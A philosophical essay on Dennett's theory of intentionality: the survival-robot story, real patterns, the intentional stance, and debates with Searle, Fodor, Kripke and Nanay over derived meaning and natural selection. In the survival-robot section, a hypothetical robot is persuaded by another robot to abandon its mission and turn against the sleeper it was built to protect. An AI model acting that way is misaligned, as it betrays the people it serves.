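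You could build a fixed installation where there is plenty of sunlight and water, but it couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway there. You choose the more expensive solution, which is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and look for energy. Dennett remarks that plants use the first method and animals use the second.

Since you will be unconscious, you can't steer the robot. It will have to recognise sources of energy, anticipate dangers and make new plans when things change. It will often have to act fast, so you give it only as much ability to tell things apart as it will probably need. In 1995 Dennett compared your position with that of the engineers who gave the Viking spacecraft its autonomy.

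If other people have the same idea, your robot will compete with theirs for energy. Some of the other robots may be cheap parasites, ready to exploit an expensive machine like yours. Your robot therefore needs to be able to weigh the risks and benefits of cooperating, and to form alliances. Its calculations will have to be quick and rough, because it can't be sure which robots will keep their promises.

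The robot also has to keep track of its own condition. In the 1987 version, Dennett said the robot would almost certainly be able to report its inner states and comment on what they meant, and that these comments would probably be the best evidence anyone could easily get. It would also do well in the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The vending machine can't do anything like this. If some extra ability turns derived intentionality into original intentionality, the robot is much more likely than the vending machine to have it.

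In the 1995 version, Dennett explained that by saying the robot "chooses" he meant only that a program can branch one way or another depending on the data it receives. He didn't want anyone to think that he had slipped free will or consciousness into the story.

You gave the robot one ultimate goal, to keep you alive until 2401. To achieve it, the robot sets itself other goals, and these may lead to projects that last a century. Some of the projects may be bad ideas. Another robot may even persuade yours to abandon its mission for another cause, and your robot might then destroy itself with you inside.

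On the view Dennett was attacking, the robot still has no meaning of its own. Its plans are about energy or allies only because the sleeper had it built for a purpose. In 1995 he called this view "client centrism", the client being the sleeper. It is least convincing when the robot has turned against the sleeper, whose interests explain why the robot exists but no longer explain what it is doing. The robot can be talked into turning against the sleeper, which weakens a defender's possible reply that it has simply gone wrong, like a faulty thermostat.

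### Survival machines for genes

Dennett took the idea for this story from *The Selfish Gene*, a book on evolution in which the biologist Dawkins (1976) described human beings as "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes". McGinn's *The Selfless Machine* quotes a passage in which Dawkins suggested that the first survival machines were probably no more than protective coats around molecules that copied themselves. As rivals appeared with better coats, survival machines became bigger and more elaborate.

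Genes travel inside an animal much as the sleeper travels inside the robot. In Edge's *A Survival Machine*, Dawkins explains that an animal carries the instructions for building it, so if something eats the animal, the instructions are lost too. The genes that still exist are the ones whose animals avoided being eaten for long enough to reproduce. Genes are "selfish" only in the sense that they have effects like these, since a molecule can't care about anything.

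Genes can't react to a predator or plan a meal, so their survival depends on bodies and brains that can. Much like the runaway robot that acts against its sleeper's interests, these bodies and brains can end up working against the genes they were built to preserve. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy, for example, doesn't pass on his genes.

We can now set out Dennett's argument in steps:

1. The robot exists because engineers built it to serve the sleeper's interests.
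2. If something exists because it serves another's interests, then it has only derived intentionality, however clever it is and whatever it goes on to do.
3. So the robot has only derived intentionality.
4. Human beings exist because natural selection built them as survival machines, which serve the interests of genes.
5. So human beings have only derived intentionality.

Anyone who wants to avoid the conclusion about human beings has to give up a premise, and the obvious one is the principle in step 2, that serving another's interests makes a thing's meaning derived. Without that principle, the robot's origins are no reason to deny it the kind of meaning we have. The argument therefore supports parity between the robot and us as far as origins go, but it doesn't settle whether both have original intentionality or neither does.

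In the 1987 version of the story, Dennett concluded directly from this result that our intentionality is derived. In the 1995 version, he gave readers a choice. They could stick to client centrism and accept that they had never had original intentionality themselves, or admit that a sophisticated enough artefact has real intentionality. He recommended the second option and said that the robot's meaning would be "exactly as real as the meaning you enjoy".

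Dennett held the same view in both works, despite the apparent change. In the 1987 essay he already allowed us to call our own intentionality real, and in the 1995 book he still called our genes its original source. He thought people and robots can have meaning that is derived and still real, as moonlight is, although he required less than Searle did for meaning to count as real.

The parity argument is less effective against Searle than against Fodor's remark about the vending machine. Searle objected to the idea that a program produces meaning. He never said that the robot lacks meaning because somebody built it for a purpose, so he did not need the principle in step 2. He could say that the robot has only the meaning that people lend it, whereas a brain produces its own, whether selection or an engineer put the brain together.

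Dennett could reply that selection favours brains only for what they do, which is to control bodies, and that the robot's computer does this too. But this reopens the 1982 dispute about control powers. The parity argument shows that being built for a purpose isn't enough to set a robot apart from us, and Searle could accept that.

### Where the borrowing ends

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett argued that our meaning is derived, and he traced its source using the example of a memorised shopping list. The list gets its meaning from the part it plays in the shopper's brain activities, which guide what she does in the shop. Her brain in turn owes its organisation to natural selection.

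Dennett used an imagined robot in a supermarket to show that something whose own meaning is derived can give meaning to something else. The robot is pushing a trolley and looking at a slip of paper covered in code. If someone asks about the code, the robot explains that it is a reminder to buy half a gallon of milk, but only if that costs less than two separate quarts, because quarts are easier to carry. The slip means this because of how the robot uses it, and the robot's own states got their meaning from its designers.

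The designers may have installed the rule about milk, or they may have built a robot that cares about costs in general and worked out the rule from experience, in which case it may later drop the rule. Dennett thought that the more the robot does for itself, the better its claim to be the author of its own meanings, and that those meanings might eventually become a mystery even to its designers.

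This example undermines one natural reason for believing in original intentionality. The reasoning is that because we ask the writer of a puzzling note what it means, the writer's thoughts can't have borrowed their meaning from anything else. But we would also ask the robot what its slip of paper means, and nobody would conclude that the robot's meaning is original.

But the borrowing can't go back forever. Aristotle called God the Unmoved Mover, the source of all motion, and Dennett joked that believers in original intentionality make human beings into "Unmeant Meaners", who give meaning to other things without having received it from anything. In the 1987 essay he first called our genes the Unmeant Meaners. He then corrected himself, because genes can't reason or represent anything, and they benefit from the design while natural selection does the designing. He concluded that if anything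 has original intentionality, it is natural selection, and "original" here means only that the intentionality comes from no further source. In the 1995 version of the robot story, Dennett names the genes as the source and leaves out the correction, although he says in an earlier chapter of the book that intentionality "percolates up from below" out of mindless processes.

Dennett thought that all meaning could be traced back to a process that represents nothing, and that this was the right kind of place to stop, though it may seem odd. If all meaning came from a written plan, we would have to ask what gave the plan its meaning. He made the same complaint about the theory that our thoughts have meaning because the brain has a language of its own, since the words of that language would also need to get their meaning from somewhere. A process with no words or plans in it doesn't raise this question.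 The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whom he quotes, wrote that "the root purposing here must be unexpressed purposing".

In 1995 Dennett compared this with the origin of life. On the Darwinian account, life arose through a long but finite series of small steps, from things that were clearly not alive to things that clearly were, with no sharp line between them. This account needs neither a first living thing quite different from everything before it nor a line of living things going back for ever. Dennett thought that meaning arose in the same way. The earliest cases are barely recognisable as meaning, and Searle would call them mere as-if intentionality, but Dennett replied that "you have to start somewhere".

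He also applied the idea to the parts of a person. Nerve cells and antibodies are tiny robots that understand nothing, and a person consists of trillions of them. So a thing made of robots can have genuine intentionality, he argued, because we have it if anything does. This argument counts against the view that mindless parts can't add up to a mind, but Searle rejected that view too, since he held that mindless brain cells together produce a mind.

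### A designer without foresight

Dennett conceded that the robot's origins differ from ours in an important way. The robot's engineers think ahead and know what they want it to do. Natural selection has no foresight or purposes, so talk of what it "wants" looks like a textbook case of as-if intentionality. If our meaning comes from natural selection, he asked, "How could the literal depend on the metaphorical?"

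He answered that selection can favour something for a reason that nobody has in mind. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic sound, but selection favoured them because they pumped well, not because of their sound. So there is a reason why we have hearts, and biologists can discover it, even though nobody thought of it or wrote it down while hearts were evolving.

The cuckoo is a more dramatic example. It hatches in another bird's nest and starts by rolling the other eggs over the edge, without knowing why. The reason is that the eggs contain rivals for the food its adoptive parents will bring, and the advantage of removing them has shaped the behaviour over many generations. Dennett called such a reason "free-floating", because neither the chick nor anything else represents it. Creatures that can state their own reasons, as we can, evolved very late.

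Selection also looks cleverer than it is, because we see only its successes. Evolution may have produced all the bad designs as well, but the animals that had them have died out.

Dennett also argued that foresight matters less than we think, even when there is a designer. Someone might set out to make a pocket watch and produce something that is useless for telling the time but makes a superb paperweight. The maker's plan doesn't settle what the thing is good for now. Similarly, the vending machine's American designers may never have thought about Panama. In the case where people fall into the habit of using it, nobody even forms an intention about what it should detect.

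That case comes closest to natural selection, but it still depends on what people want. The Panamanians never decided what the device was for, yet it has the job of detecting quarter-balboas only because they wanted to be paid for their drinks. Natural selection doesn't want anything, so Dennett needs a stronger claim, that a state can acquire a meaning just because selection favoured it for what it does, without anyone wanting anything. Nanay grants that the lack of a prior plan needn't be a problem for Dennett, as long as selection explains our intentionality in the way that a programmer's design explains a computer's, but he argues that selection doesn't explain it in that way.

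## In what sense Dennett thinks meaning is real

Dennett said that the survival robot's meaning would be as real as ours. How real that makes it depends on how real he thinks ours is, since someone who believed that no thought is really about anything could make the same claim. His account of what makes meaning real begins with how people predict one another's behavior.

### The intentional stance

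You could predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits and the laws of physics, which Dennett calls taking the physical stance. You could also take the design stance and assume that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. *Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, uses a computer as its example of this. Or you could take the intentional stance, by assuming that the machine wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and asking what a sensible player would do in its place. This is by far the quickest method, but it will mislead you if the program is bad at chess or develops a fault.

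People constantly take the intentional stance towards one another. They ask what it would be rational for someone to do, given what she believes and wants, which lets them predict what she will do even in situations they have never met before. Dennett (1994), in *Get Real*, denied that they do this by learning thousands of psychological laws. When a prediction fails, they change their minds about what she believes. If a professor is hunting for keys that are in plain view, for example, they conclude that she hasn't seen them.

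One could rescue any interpretation this way with enough ingenuity, but the excuses soon become absurd. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) imagined someone insisting that a woman didn't believe her gun was loaded because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates.

One can also take the intentional stance towards a lectern and say that it wants to stay where it is, but this adds nothing, because we can already predict from physics that it will stay put. Thermostats are a harder case, because Dennett was willing to take the stance towards them and many readers thought this ridiculous. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Bennett (1993) proposed reserving beliefs and desires for things whose behaviour is unified by a goal and not by a single mechanism. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. An animal looking for food, by contrast, may run,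 swim, climb or dig, and it may be following a smell or a sound. These episodes are united by being ways of getting food, and they share no chemical feature that sets them apart from the rest of the animal's behaviour.

Dennett sometimes reasoned this way but never made it a rule. If he had, he could have agreed with Searle that thermostats don't have beliefs. The survival robot would still have beliefs, because Bennett's condition concerns how complex a thing's behaviour is and applies equally to animals and machines.

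### What makes a pattern real

Dennett used to call his view "instrumentalism", which usually means treating a theory as a tool for prediction, whether or not the theory is true. He later thought choosing this label had been "a tactical error", as Stich notes in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*. In "Real Patterns" he tried to show there is a respectable position between saying that beliefs are things in the head, like blood vessels, and saying that they don't exist.

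Dennett started with a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes five black squares. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but stating the rule takes far fewer. If a printer gets some of the dots wrong, you can still state the rule and list the exceptions. This is shorter than the dot-by-dot description unless there are so many errors that the list of exceptions cancels the saving.

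Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a list of every item, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". People's eyes and interests affect which patterns they notice, but a pattern that nobody notices is still there. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, argues that human learning can be understood as extracting real patterns from sensory input.

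A more elaborate example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and any other cell will be off. Under this rule, some groups of five cells, known as gliders, move across the grid. Gliders and other shapes can act as the parts of a computer, and a big enough computer on the grid could play chess.

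Someone who knew only the rule could predict this computer perfectly, but would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised it was playing chess could just look for White's best move. This sometimes fails, but it takes far less work. Dennett thought we save as much work when we predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him. Nobody could predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

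Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs could be real only if the brain also contained the pattern, as sentences in an inner language. Dennett saw no need for this. Birds' wings obey the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them. Similarly, many small processes in the brain could together produce sensible behaviour, although none of them looks like a belief.

Astrologers also believe they have found patterns in human affairs. If being useful or popular were enough to make a pattern real, Dennett would have to accept theirs. He answered that nobody has ever become rich by betting on astrological predictions, only by selling them. People who bet on what others will do, based on what those others believe and want, do far better than chance.

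Philosophers still dispute how realist this makes Dennett. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear and proposes a stricter test, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short computer program could interpret it that way. This test would help against Searle's claim that his wall is running Wordstar. To find Wordstar in the wall, we would need a list matching each arrangement of molecules with a state of the program, so the pattern would come from the list rather than the wall.

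### The two black boxes

Some philosophers object that if a state's meaning depends on its function, the meaning can't affect what happens. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett answered them with a story about two black boxes joined by a copper wire. Box A has two buttons, alpha and beta, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Over billions of trials, scientists find that pressing alpha makes the red light flash and pressing beta makes the green light flash, with almost no exceptions.

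When the scientists tap the wire, they discover that each press sends a different string of ten thousand ones and zeros. Each box contains an ordinary computer. They can trace every step from a particular string to the flash of a light, but they can't find anything that all the "red" strings have in common. If they alter a string even slightly, the amber light nearly always comes on.

Al and Bo, the two programmers who built the boxes, then explain how they work. Each had spent years filling a database with facts about the world, along with rules for deriving more. Pressing alpha makes box A pick something that is true according to its database, write it as an English sentence in computer code, fill up the string with random bits and send it. Pressing beta makes box A send a falsehood instead. Box B translates the sentence into its own programming language and checks it against its own database.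 The light is red if the sentence is true, green if it is false and amber if the string isn't a proper English sentence.

Now anyone can predict what a new string will do. "Houses are bigger than peanuts" will turn on the red light, and a sentence to the effect that New York is the capital of Spain will turn on the green one. Before Al and Bo explained this, the scientists could only find out by feeding the string to box B or working through B's whole program by hand. The regularity holds because both databases describe the same world. Dennett made the two computers as different as possible inside so that nobody could explain it by matching up their parts. He concluded that the regularity is causal and that nobody can explain it without treating the strings as true or false.

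This is convincing as a point about explanation, but truth has a less direct role than it may seem. Suppose a country moves its capital and neither programmer updates his database. A sentence naming the old capital is now false, but it still turns on the red light because the light responds to agreement with box B's database. Dennett allowed for a description of the red strings along these lines. The truth of most of the entries instead explains why two databases that different people built agree so well.

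Whether the meaning of a string *causes* the flash depends on what counts as a cause. For Dennett, if changing one thing reliably changes another, the first causes the second. His example is a restaurant window sign that says "Free Lunch". The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it says will affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. By this standard, meanings are causes. Some philosophers think a cause must do more than this, and point out that the physical steps already account for every flash and every customer. These philosophers can accept everything in the story of the black boxes, so it doesn't refute them.

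Searle could accept all of this too. He would say that the strings have meaning only because Al and Bo speak English and built the boxes to handle English sentences. Dennett described the boxes as automated encyclopedias that don't think, and he moved on to the survival robot because he expected this objection. So the boxes show that we may need to talk about meaning to explain what a machine does, even if the meaning is borrowed.

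### When two readings fit equally well

Dennett thinks meaning can be real without being exact. In "Evolution, Error and Intentionality", he imagines a man called Jones travelling to Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that it has "schmorses" where we have horses. Only a biologist with special equipment could tell the two animals apart. Jones sees a schmorse and thinks he is seeing a horse.

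Jones is mistaken if his concept of a horse covers only the species he knew on Earth, but right if it covers any animal that looks and behaves like a horse. According to Dennett, Searle and Fodor would say that Jones's thought must have one meaning or the other, however hard it may be to find out which. Dennett thought there might be no answer. If Jones knows a lot of biology, his concept may well be tied to the species, but if the difference has never mattered to anything he has said, done or been disposed to do, nothing settles which meaning his thought has. In the 1995 version, Dennett pointed out that the puzzle disappears if we tell the story about tables. Things on another planet that look like tables and serve as tables are tables, and some people's concept of a horse may be just as broad.

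His other example is a tribe whose word "glug" refers to an invisible, explosive gas that they sometimes find in their marshes. All the glug they have found so far was methane. Visitors then show them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They are wrong if the word means methane, but right if it means any gas made of hydrogen and carbon. Chemistry doesn't settle which meaning is correct, because both are good chemical categories and the tribe knows no chemistry. Once they learn some, they will have to choose. Until then, Dennett says, there is no fact about which they mean: "there is nothing to tell".

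Dennett's view of glug is fairly easy to accept, since people often use a word for years without deciding what to say about unusual cases. But he thought the same could happen with important questions about someone's mind. In "Real Patterns", two observers interpret a woman called Ella. They agree about most of what she believes and wants, but one predicts that she will take her own life and the other doesn't. Each has a good overall record and treats his failed predictions as noise. Dennett argued that even if one of them is right about this, the other may do better elsewhere, and there may be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs.

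The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures in different numbers. Dennett's claim is more radical, because his two observers make different predictions. He conceded that in Ella's last moments the evidence would favour one of them, and that someone who studied her brain closely enough might have known earlier, but he replied that studying her brain this way would mean giving up the intentional stance for a more detailed one. But if the details of her brain show that she had made a decision, they look like evidence about what she intended, and it isn't clear why an interpreter should be free to ignore them. Dennett has shown at most that such a tie is possible, not that it ever happens over anything so serious.

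These examples also don't show that our meaning is derived. Dennett wrote as if derived meaning must be open to rival readings, and Bennett couldn't see why. A contract gets its meaning from the people who use its language, but it can be very precise. And someone who believes in original intentionality can accept that many thoughts are vague.

### Whether we know what we mean

It is harder to accept that there might be no fact about what one's own thoughts mean. The philosopher Saul Kripke illustrated this with an invented operation, "quus", which gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If you have never added a number as large as 57, every sum you have done fits quus as well as plus. Yet if someone asks you for 68 plus 57, it seems absurd to say that nothing about you makes 125 right and 5 wrong.

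In a passage that Dennett quotes, Kripke called it "bizarre" to suppose that we have no direct access to such facts, and said that he surely knew, "with a fair degree of certainty", that he meant plus. He was setting out a possible answer to a sceptic, not simply stating his own view, though he had some sympathy with it. The example is more troubling for Dennett than glug is, because the meaning of "plus" doesn't feel unsettled, and we don't guess which operation we had in mind by watching ourselves do sums.

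Fodor wanted to find a fact that fixes meaning without relying on introspection. Suppose he sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says "horse". He argued that this mistake depends on his correct uses of the word, because cows can make him say "horse" only if the word already means horse, whereas horses would make him say it even if he never confused the two. Dennett asked how Fodor could know, without introspecting or asking what the word was for, that it meant "horse" and not "horse or anything that looks like one".

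Fodor could answer that the dependence exists whether or not anyone knows about it. But Jones calls a schmorse a horse for the same reasons he calls a horse a horse, so it is hard to see why one use should depend on the other.

Dennett's reply to Kripke was that we have no special authority over what our thoughts mean. Looking inside the vending machine wouldn't have revealed that its state had a new meaning in Panama, and he thought that our thoughts could also change meaning without introspection revealing it. Some of his opponents, including Fred Dretske and Tyler Burge, agreed that we can be wrong about what we mean but thought there was always a fact about what we mean, which Dennett denied.

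One can share Kripke's confidence without accepting that there is always a fact about what we mean. A member of the tribe can correctly say, "By 'glug' I mean glug", but that doesn't settle whether acetylene counts as glug. Similarly, my certainty that by "plus" I mean plus doesn't show that I have inspected a fact that rules out every rival interpretation.

Dennett could also have given a better answer to the quus example than he did. He says there is no fact about which of two readings is right only when they are equally good, and these aren't. Quus is more complicated than plus, with a pointless exception at 57, and nobody counting sheep or money would have a reason to follow it. By the tests of simplicity and rationality, you meant plus. Kripke would probably object that this gets things backwards, and that plus is the best interpretation because it is what you meant. But Dennett can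 at least agree that 5 is the wrong answer.

### Whether Dennett levels down

In his November 1995 review, Searle said that people who believe in thinking computers were wrong to see Dennett as an ally. Most of them hope that a computer could have mental contents like ours. According to Searle, Dennett puts people and computers on the same level because he thinks "there never were any such things as intrinsic mental contents to start with". If so, Dennett can say that a robot's meaning is as real as ours only because he denies that people have intrinsic mental contents either.

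Searle is right that Dennett denies intrinsic contents, but Dennett doesn't deny contents altogether. In *Get Real*, Dennett pointed out that biologists shrug off the question of whether herring gulls and lesser black-backed gulls are truly different species, without concluding that there are no gulls. He thought that beliefs were like this, and that talk of exactly what someone believes is a simplification that works very well except in awkward cases. He happily accepted a critic's label of "superficialist", meaning someone who doesn't look for a deeper fact behind the patterns, and he called the demand for such facts "hysterical realism".

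Dennett's patterns even pass the rough test Searle applied to money and gravity. The chess player on Conway's grid would exist if nobody had ever looked at it, and so would the order in a person's behaviour. The observer only chooses between equally good readings. So Dennett's meanings are mostly observer-independent, although he thinks they are derived.

Searle could accept that the patterns are real and still call them patterns of as-if intentionality. A robot might have no beliefs even if it behaved exactly as if it did and we could predict its behavior only by attributing beliefs to it. Searle made this point by comparison with a toy gun. Dennett would say that a toy gun that did everything a gun does would be a gun. This is persuasive about guns, because we know what they are for, but less so about beliefs, because the two men disagree about whether a belief is anything more than what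 it does.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that tests Dennett's view. It holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous stored list. Dennett answered by supposing that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night preparing witty replies to anything people might say to him. We might admire Wilde less, but the jokes would still be his. Similarly, someone must have worked out the replies on Block's list, so real thinking produced them, even if it happened earlier and somewhere else.

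Dennett admitted, however, that such a list could in principle exist without anyone having thought of the replies. The machine's conversation would then show all the patterns of intelligent talk, but there would never have been a thinker. He didn't worry about this, because it will never happen in practice. The possibility still suggests that patterns in outward behaviour aren't quite enough for meaning, and that it matters how a thing produces them. This doesn't count against a functionally equivalent robot, which also works as we do on the inside.

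Dennett called his position "mild realism", though he declined to say whether it was a sort of realism or instrumentalism. The label seems fair. He thinks most claims about what people believe are right or wrong regardless of what anyone finds it useful to say, which is more than an instrumentalist needs to accept. Bennett thought the talk of "stances" made Dennett sound less of a realist than he was. But Dennett also thinks that where the patterns don't settle what someone believes, there is no fact about it, and a stronger realist like Fodor would reject that.

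Searle's charge is half right. Dennett grants the robot less meaning than many people believe their own thoughts have, but he does grant it some, and he thinks we have never had more. If he is right, a functionally equivalent robot living among us would have beliefs as real as ours, because the same patterns would be there to find. Evolution plays no part in this argument, but as the vending machine example showed, Dennett needs more than patterns in a thing's own behaviour to say what its states mean. For living things, he looked to natural selection.

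## Whether natural selection can be a source of meaning

Dennett's account assumes that natural selection favours things for reasons, so that a heart is for pumping and a frog's eye is for spotting food. Searle denied this because he thought that nature contains causes and effects but no functions. If he was right, selection has no purposes that could give our thoughts their meaning.

### Whether hearts have a function

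In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle said that there is no factual difference, as far as the heart is concerned, between saying that it causes the pumping of blood and saying that its function is to pump blood. The word "function" adds only that pumping matters to us, because we care about survival.

Searle thought Darwin had shown that the apparent purposes of living things are an illusion. People used to say that a plant turns its leaves towards the sun because it wants to survive. We now know that a hormone called auxin moves the leaves, and that plants whose leaves turn this way are more likely to survive. Survival is an effect of the movement rather than the goal that explains it. Searle concluded that anyone who looks to evolution for real purposes has misunderstood Darwin.

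Searle (1995) thought that we can speak of better and worse hearts only because we have already decided what we want from them, just as nobody calls one stone better than another until someone wants a paperweight. In *The Construction of Social Reality*, he imagined people who think the most important thing in the world is to glorify God by making thumping noises. They would say that the heart's function is to thump, and that a noisier heart is better. People who valued death above everything else would say that cancer's function is to bring death sooner, although hearts and tumours would be just as they are now.

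As Searle acknowledged, many philosophers of biology disagree. Larry Wright proposed a definition of function that leaves out our values. On his view, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z and Z is a result of X's being there. By this definition, the heart's function is to pump blood, since hearts exist today partly because our ancestors' hearts pumped blood. Searle answered that the definition also fits colds, which spread cold germs and wouldn't exist if they didn't, but nobody thinks the function of colds is to spread germs.

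This example is less absurd than it sounds. Sneezing carries a virus to new hosts, and a virus that causes more sneezing may become common for that reason, so a biologist could reasonably say that sneezing has a function for the virus. Perhaps we hesitate to say so because we want the patient to recover. That would support Searle's view of how we use the word "function", but the virus would spread the same way whatever we wanted.

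Searle's other objection to Wright, which matters more for meaning, was that a list of causes and effects can never include what something is supposed to do. A safety valve is supposed to prevent explosions, even if it is so badly made that it never does. Similarly, beliefs can be false, and he held that standards such as truth can't belong to a system of blind causes. He thought functions depend on what someone values, so something must already have thoughts before anything can have a function. Dennett explains thoughts in terms of functions, which from Searle's point of view reverses the correct order.

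### Aeroplane wings and eagles' wings

Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, argued that Searle's view has the ridiculous consequence that an aeroplane's wings are really for flying, because engineers designed them for it, but an eagle's wings are not. If one biologist said that eagles' wings are adaptations for flying and another said that they are racks for displaying decorative feathers, Searle would, according to Dennett, have to say that neither was closer to the truth.

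Searle's best answer comes from his 1995 book, where he treats the two kinds of wing alike because he holds that all functions, including those of artefacts, are observer-relative. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* quotes his main example, in which an object is a screwdriver only because people use it, make it or think of it as one. He does distinguish the uses people make of things from the functions we mention when explaining how an organism lives. An eagle's wings have a function of the second kind, and they keep working whether or not anyone is paying attention.

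He can also say that the biologist who thinks wings are display racks is wrong. What wings are for needn't be a matter of opinion, just as the value of a banknote isn't. Once we take for granted that survival and reproduction are valuable, we can discover how wings contribute to them, and eagles' wings do so mainly by letting eagles fly.

This is a good answer, but giving it means conceding something to Dennett. The biologist is wrong because of what happened to the eagle's ancestors, which would have happened even if nobody had ever valued survival. Searle's imaginary worshippers could also learn from the history of hearts that they became common because they pumped blood. So that history distinguishes one of the heart's effects from the others, regardless of our values. Searle can still deny that this effect is a purpose, but then we need to ask whether Dennett needs purposes or only facts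 of this kind.

Dennett and Searle were closer on this point than the argument about wings suggests. In the same review, Dennett recalled that people had viewed him with suspicion for suggesting that functions depend to some extent on the observer. He complained that Searle left no room for anything between brute fact and falsehood.

### Selection for a trait and selection of it

The philosopher Elliott Sober used a child's toy to explain how a blind process can favour one feature over another. A closed tube contains balls of several sizes, and each size has its own colour. Shelves divide the tube, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom, so when a child shakes it, only the smallest balls, which are green, fall all the way down. Sober said that there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* being small. If someone painted a small ball red, it would still reach the bottom,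 and a large green ball would not.

The same distinction applies to Dennett's example of the heart. Choi (2025), in *Can Natural Teleology Ground Logic?*, accepts that hearts were selected for pumping and not for making noise, even if the laws of nature ensure that every pumping heart also makes noise. This gives a modest sense to Dennett's claim that there were reasons before there was anyone to have them.

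A critic named Ringen suggested that biologists can establish what a trait was selected for without talking about what Mother Nature "had in mind". Dennett (1993) disagreed in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*. He thought that a biologist who works out what a trait is for is doing the same thing as someone who works out what a person wants. The biologist assumes that the trait is a good solution to some problem, much as we assume that people are fairly rational, and neither assumption is ever quite true.

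Ringen discussed snails whose parasites castrate them, and said that biologists' principles predict that the snails will evolve the best response. Dennett answered that they might or might not. If they don't, the parasites may wipe out the snails and therefore themselves, or the two may continue together in some sort of cycle. Selection can only filter the variations that happen to arise, so a good solution isn't guaranteed.

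Dennett thought that engineers differ from selection only in degree. A dull engineer will use a good design if she thinks of it, but she may never think of it. A brilliant one sees the reasons for and against a design. This comparison seems to leave out that even the dull engineer can consider a design and reject it before she builds anything, whereas selection can't act on a design that no organism has yet. Dennett would reply that the ability to think ahead also evolved gradually. That may be true, but it doesn't show that selection can think ahead at all.

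Ringen's suggestion would give Dennett facts that don't depend on observers, but then the "intentionality" of natural selection would just be a figurative name for certain causes. If Dennett is right that we can't do without interpretation, it's less clear why selection's reasons aren't observer-relative, as Searle says they are. Dennett could reply, as he does about beliefs, that the interpreter finds a pattern that is there anyway. This reply works well for hearts and wings, because their histories clearly favour one interpretation.

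Natural selection works less well as a source of meaning for particular thoughts. Searle asked how it would account for the belief that Flaubert was a better novelist than Balzac. None of our distant ancestors left more offspring by believing this. Dennett can say that selection produced brains that learn, and that what a person learns and does determines what their particular thoughts mean. But then selection has very little to do with the difference between admiring Flaubert and admiring Balzac.

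Choi adapts Kripke's "quus" to logic by inventing a word that works like "if" in sentences of fewer than fifty symbols but makes any longer sentence false. Alice has judged only one longer sentence in her life. She called it false, although it is true if her "if" means what ours does. A follower of Dennett might say she made a mistake, because evolution gave us the ability to reason so that we could get from true beliefs to other true beliefs. Choi objects that whether Alice's sentence is true depends on what she means by "if", so we can't use its truth to work out what she means.

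Another, simpler problem is that selection probably couldn't have favoured one meaning of "if" over the other. It could favour hearts for pumping and not for their noise because only the pumping helped. But our ancestors presumably reasoned in short steps, where both meanings lead to the same conclusions and actions. Dennett can still say that the ordinary meaning is a better interpretation because it is simpler, but then he is relying on simplicity rather than selection.

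### Nanay's objections

Nanay argues that selection can't explain our minds in the way that Dennett's argument requires. One of his objections comes from Sober, who thought that selection only gets rid of things. Suppose an animal has a son and a daughter, and the daughter has a useful new mutation. The son lacks it and dies young. The daughter later has a daughter of her own, who has the useful trait because her mother passed it on. The granddaughter would have the trait even if her uncle had lived. Sober concluded that selection explains why some individuals are missing, but not why those who remain have the traits they have.

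The philosopher Karen Neander accepted this for simple kinds of selection. If several sorts of clay crystal are growing in a pool, the fastest-growing sort may crowd out the others, but the crystals themselves don't change. She thought living things are different because changes accumulate over generations. For example, once selection has made a simple light-sensitive patch common, the next improvement could appear in many more animals. Selection then seems to be part of the reason animals have eyes.

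Nanay objects that Dennett relies on a disputed claim. He doesn't say that Sober's argument succeeds, and has himself defended a reply to Sober for cases where resources are limited. He also grants that Dennett needs selection to explain only why human beings in general have minds, not why any particular person does. Sober accepted that selection can explain how common a trait is, so this objection doesn't weaken Dennett's position much.

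Nanay's other objection is that a thing isn't derived from everything that helps to explain it. His shirt is white partly because he didn't drip coffee on it that morning, but its colour isn't "derived" from that. When we call a computer's meaning derived, he says, we mean that the programmer's design is enough to explain what the computer is supposed to do. Likewise, a corkscrew's design is enough to explain why it is for opening bottles, even if nobody ever opens one with it.

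He then asks whether selection is enough to explain what my heart is supposed to do. Selection favoured my ancestors' hearts for pumping blood, but this explains what my heart is supposed to do only if mine is the same kind of thing as theirs. We can't use a shared function to establish that they are the same kind, since the function is what we are trying to explain. We can't use shape either, because a fish's heart has one auricle and an amphibian's has two, and a malformed heart is still a heart.

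Descent seems more promising, but it would group an eagle's wing with the ancient amphibian foreleg it descends from, and a wing isn't a leg. If we counted only recent ancestors, Nanay says, we would have to explain why an eagle's eye is still the same kind of thing as that amphibian's eye. He thinks the only relevant difference is that selection gave the forelimbs a new function and left the eyes with their old one, but appealing to function makes the explanation circular. He concludes that a computer's intentionality is derived in a sense in which ours is not, though he doesn't think this shows that computers can't think.

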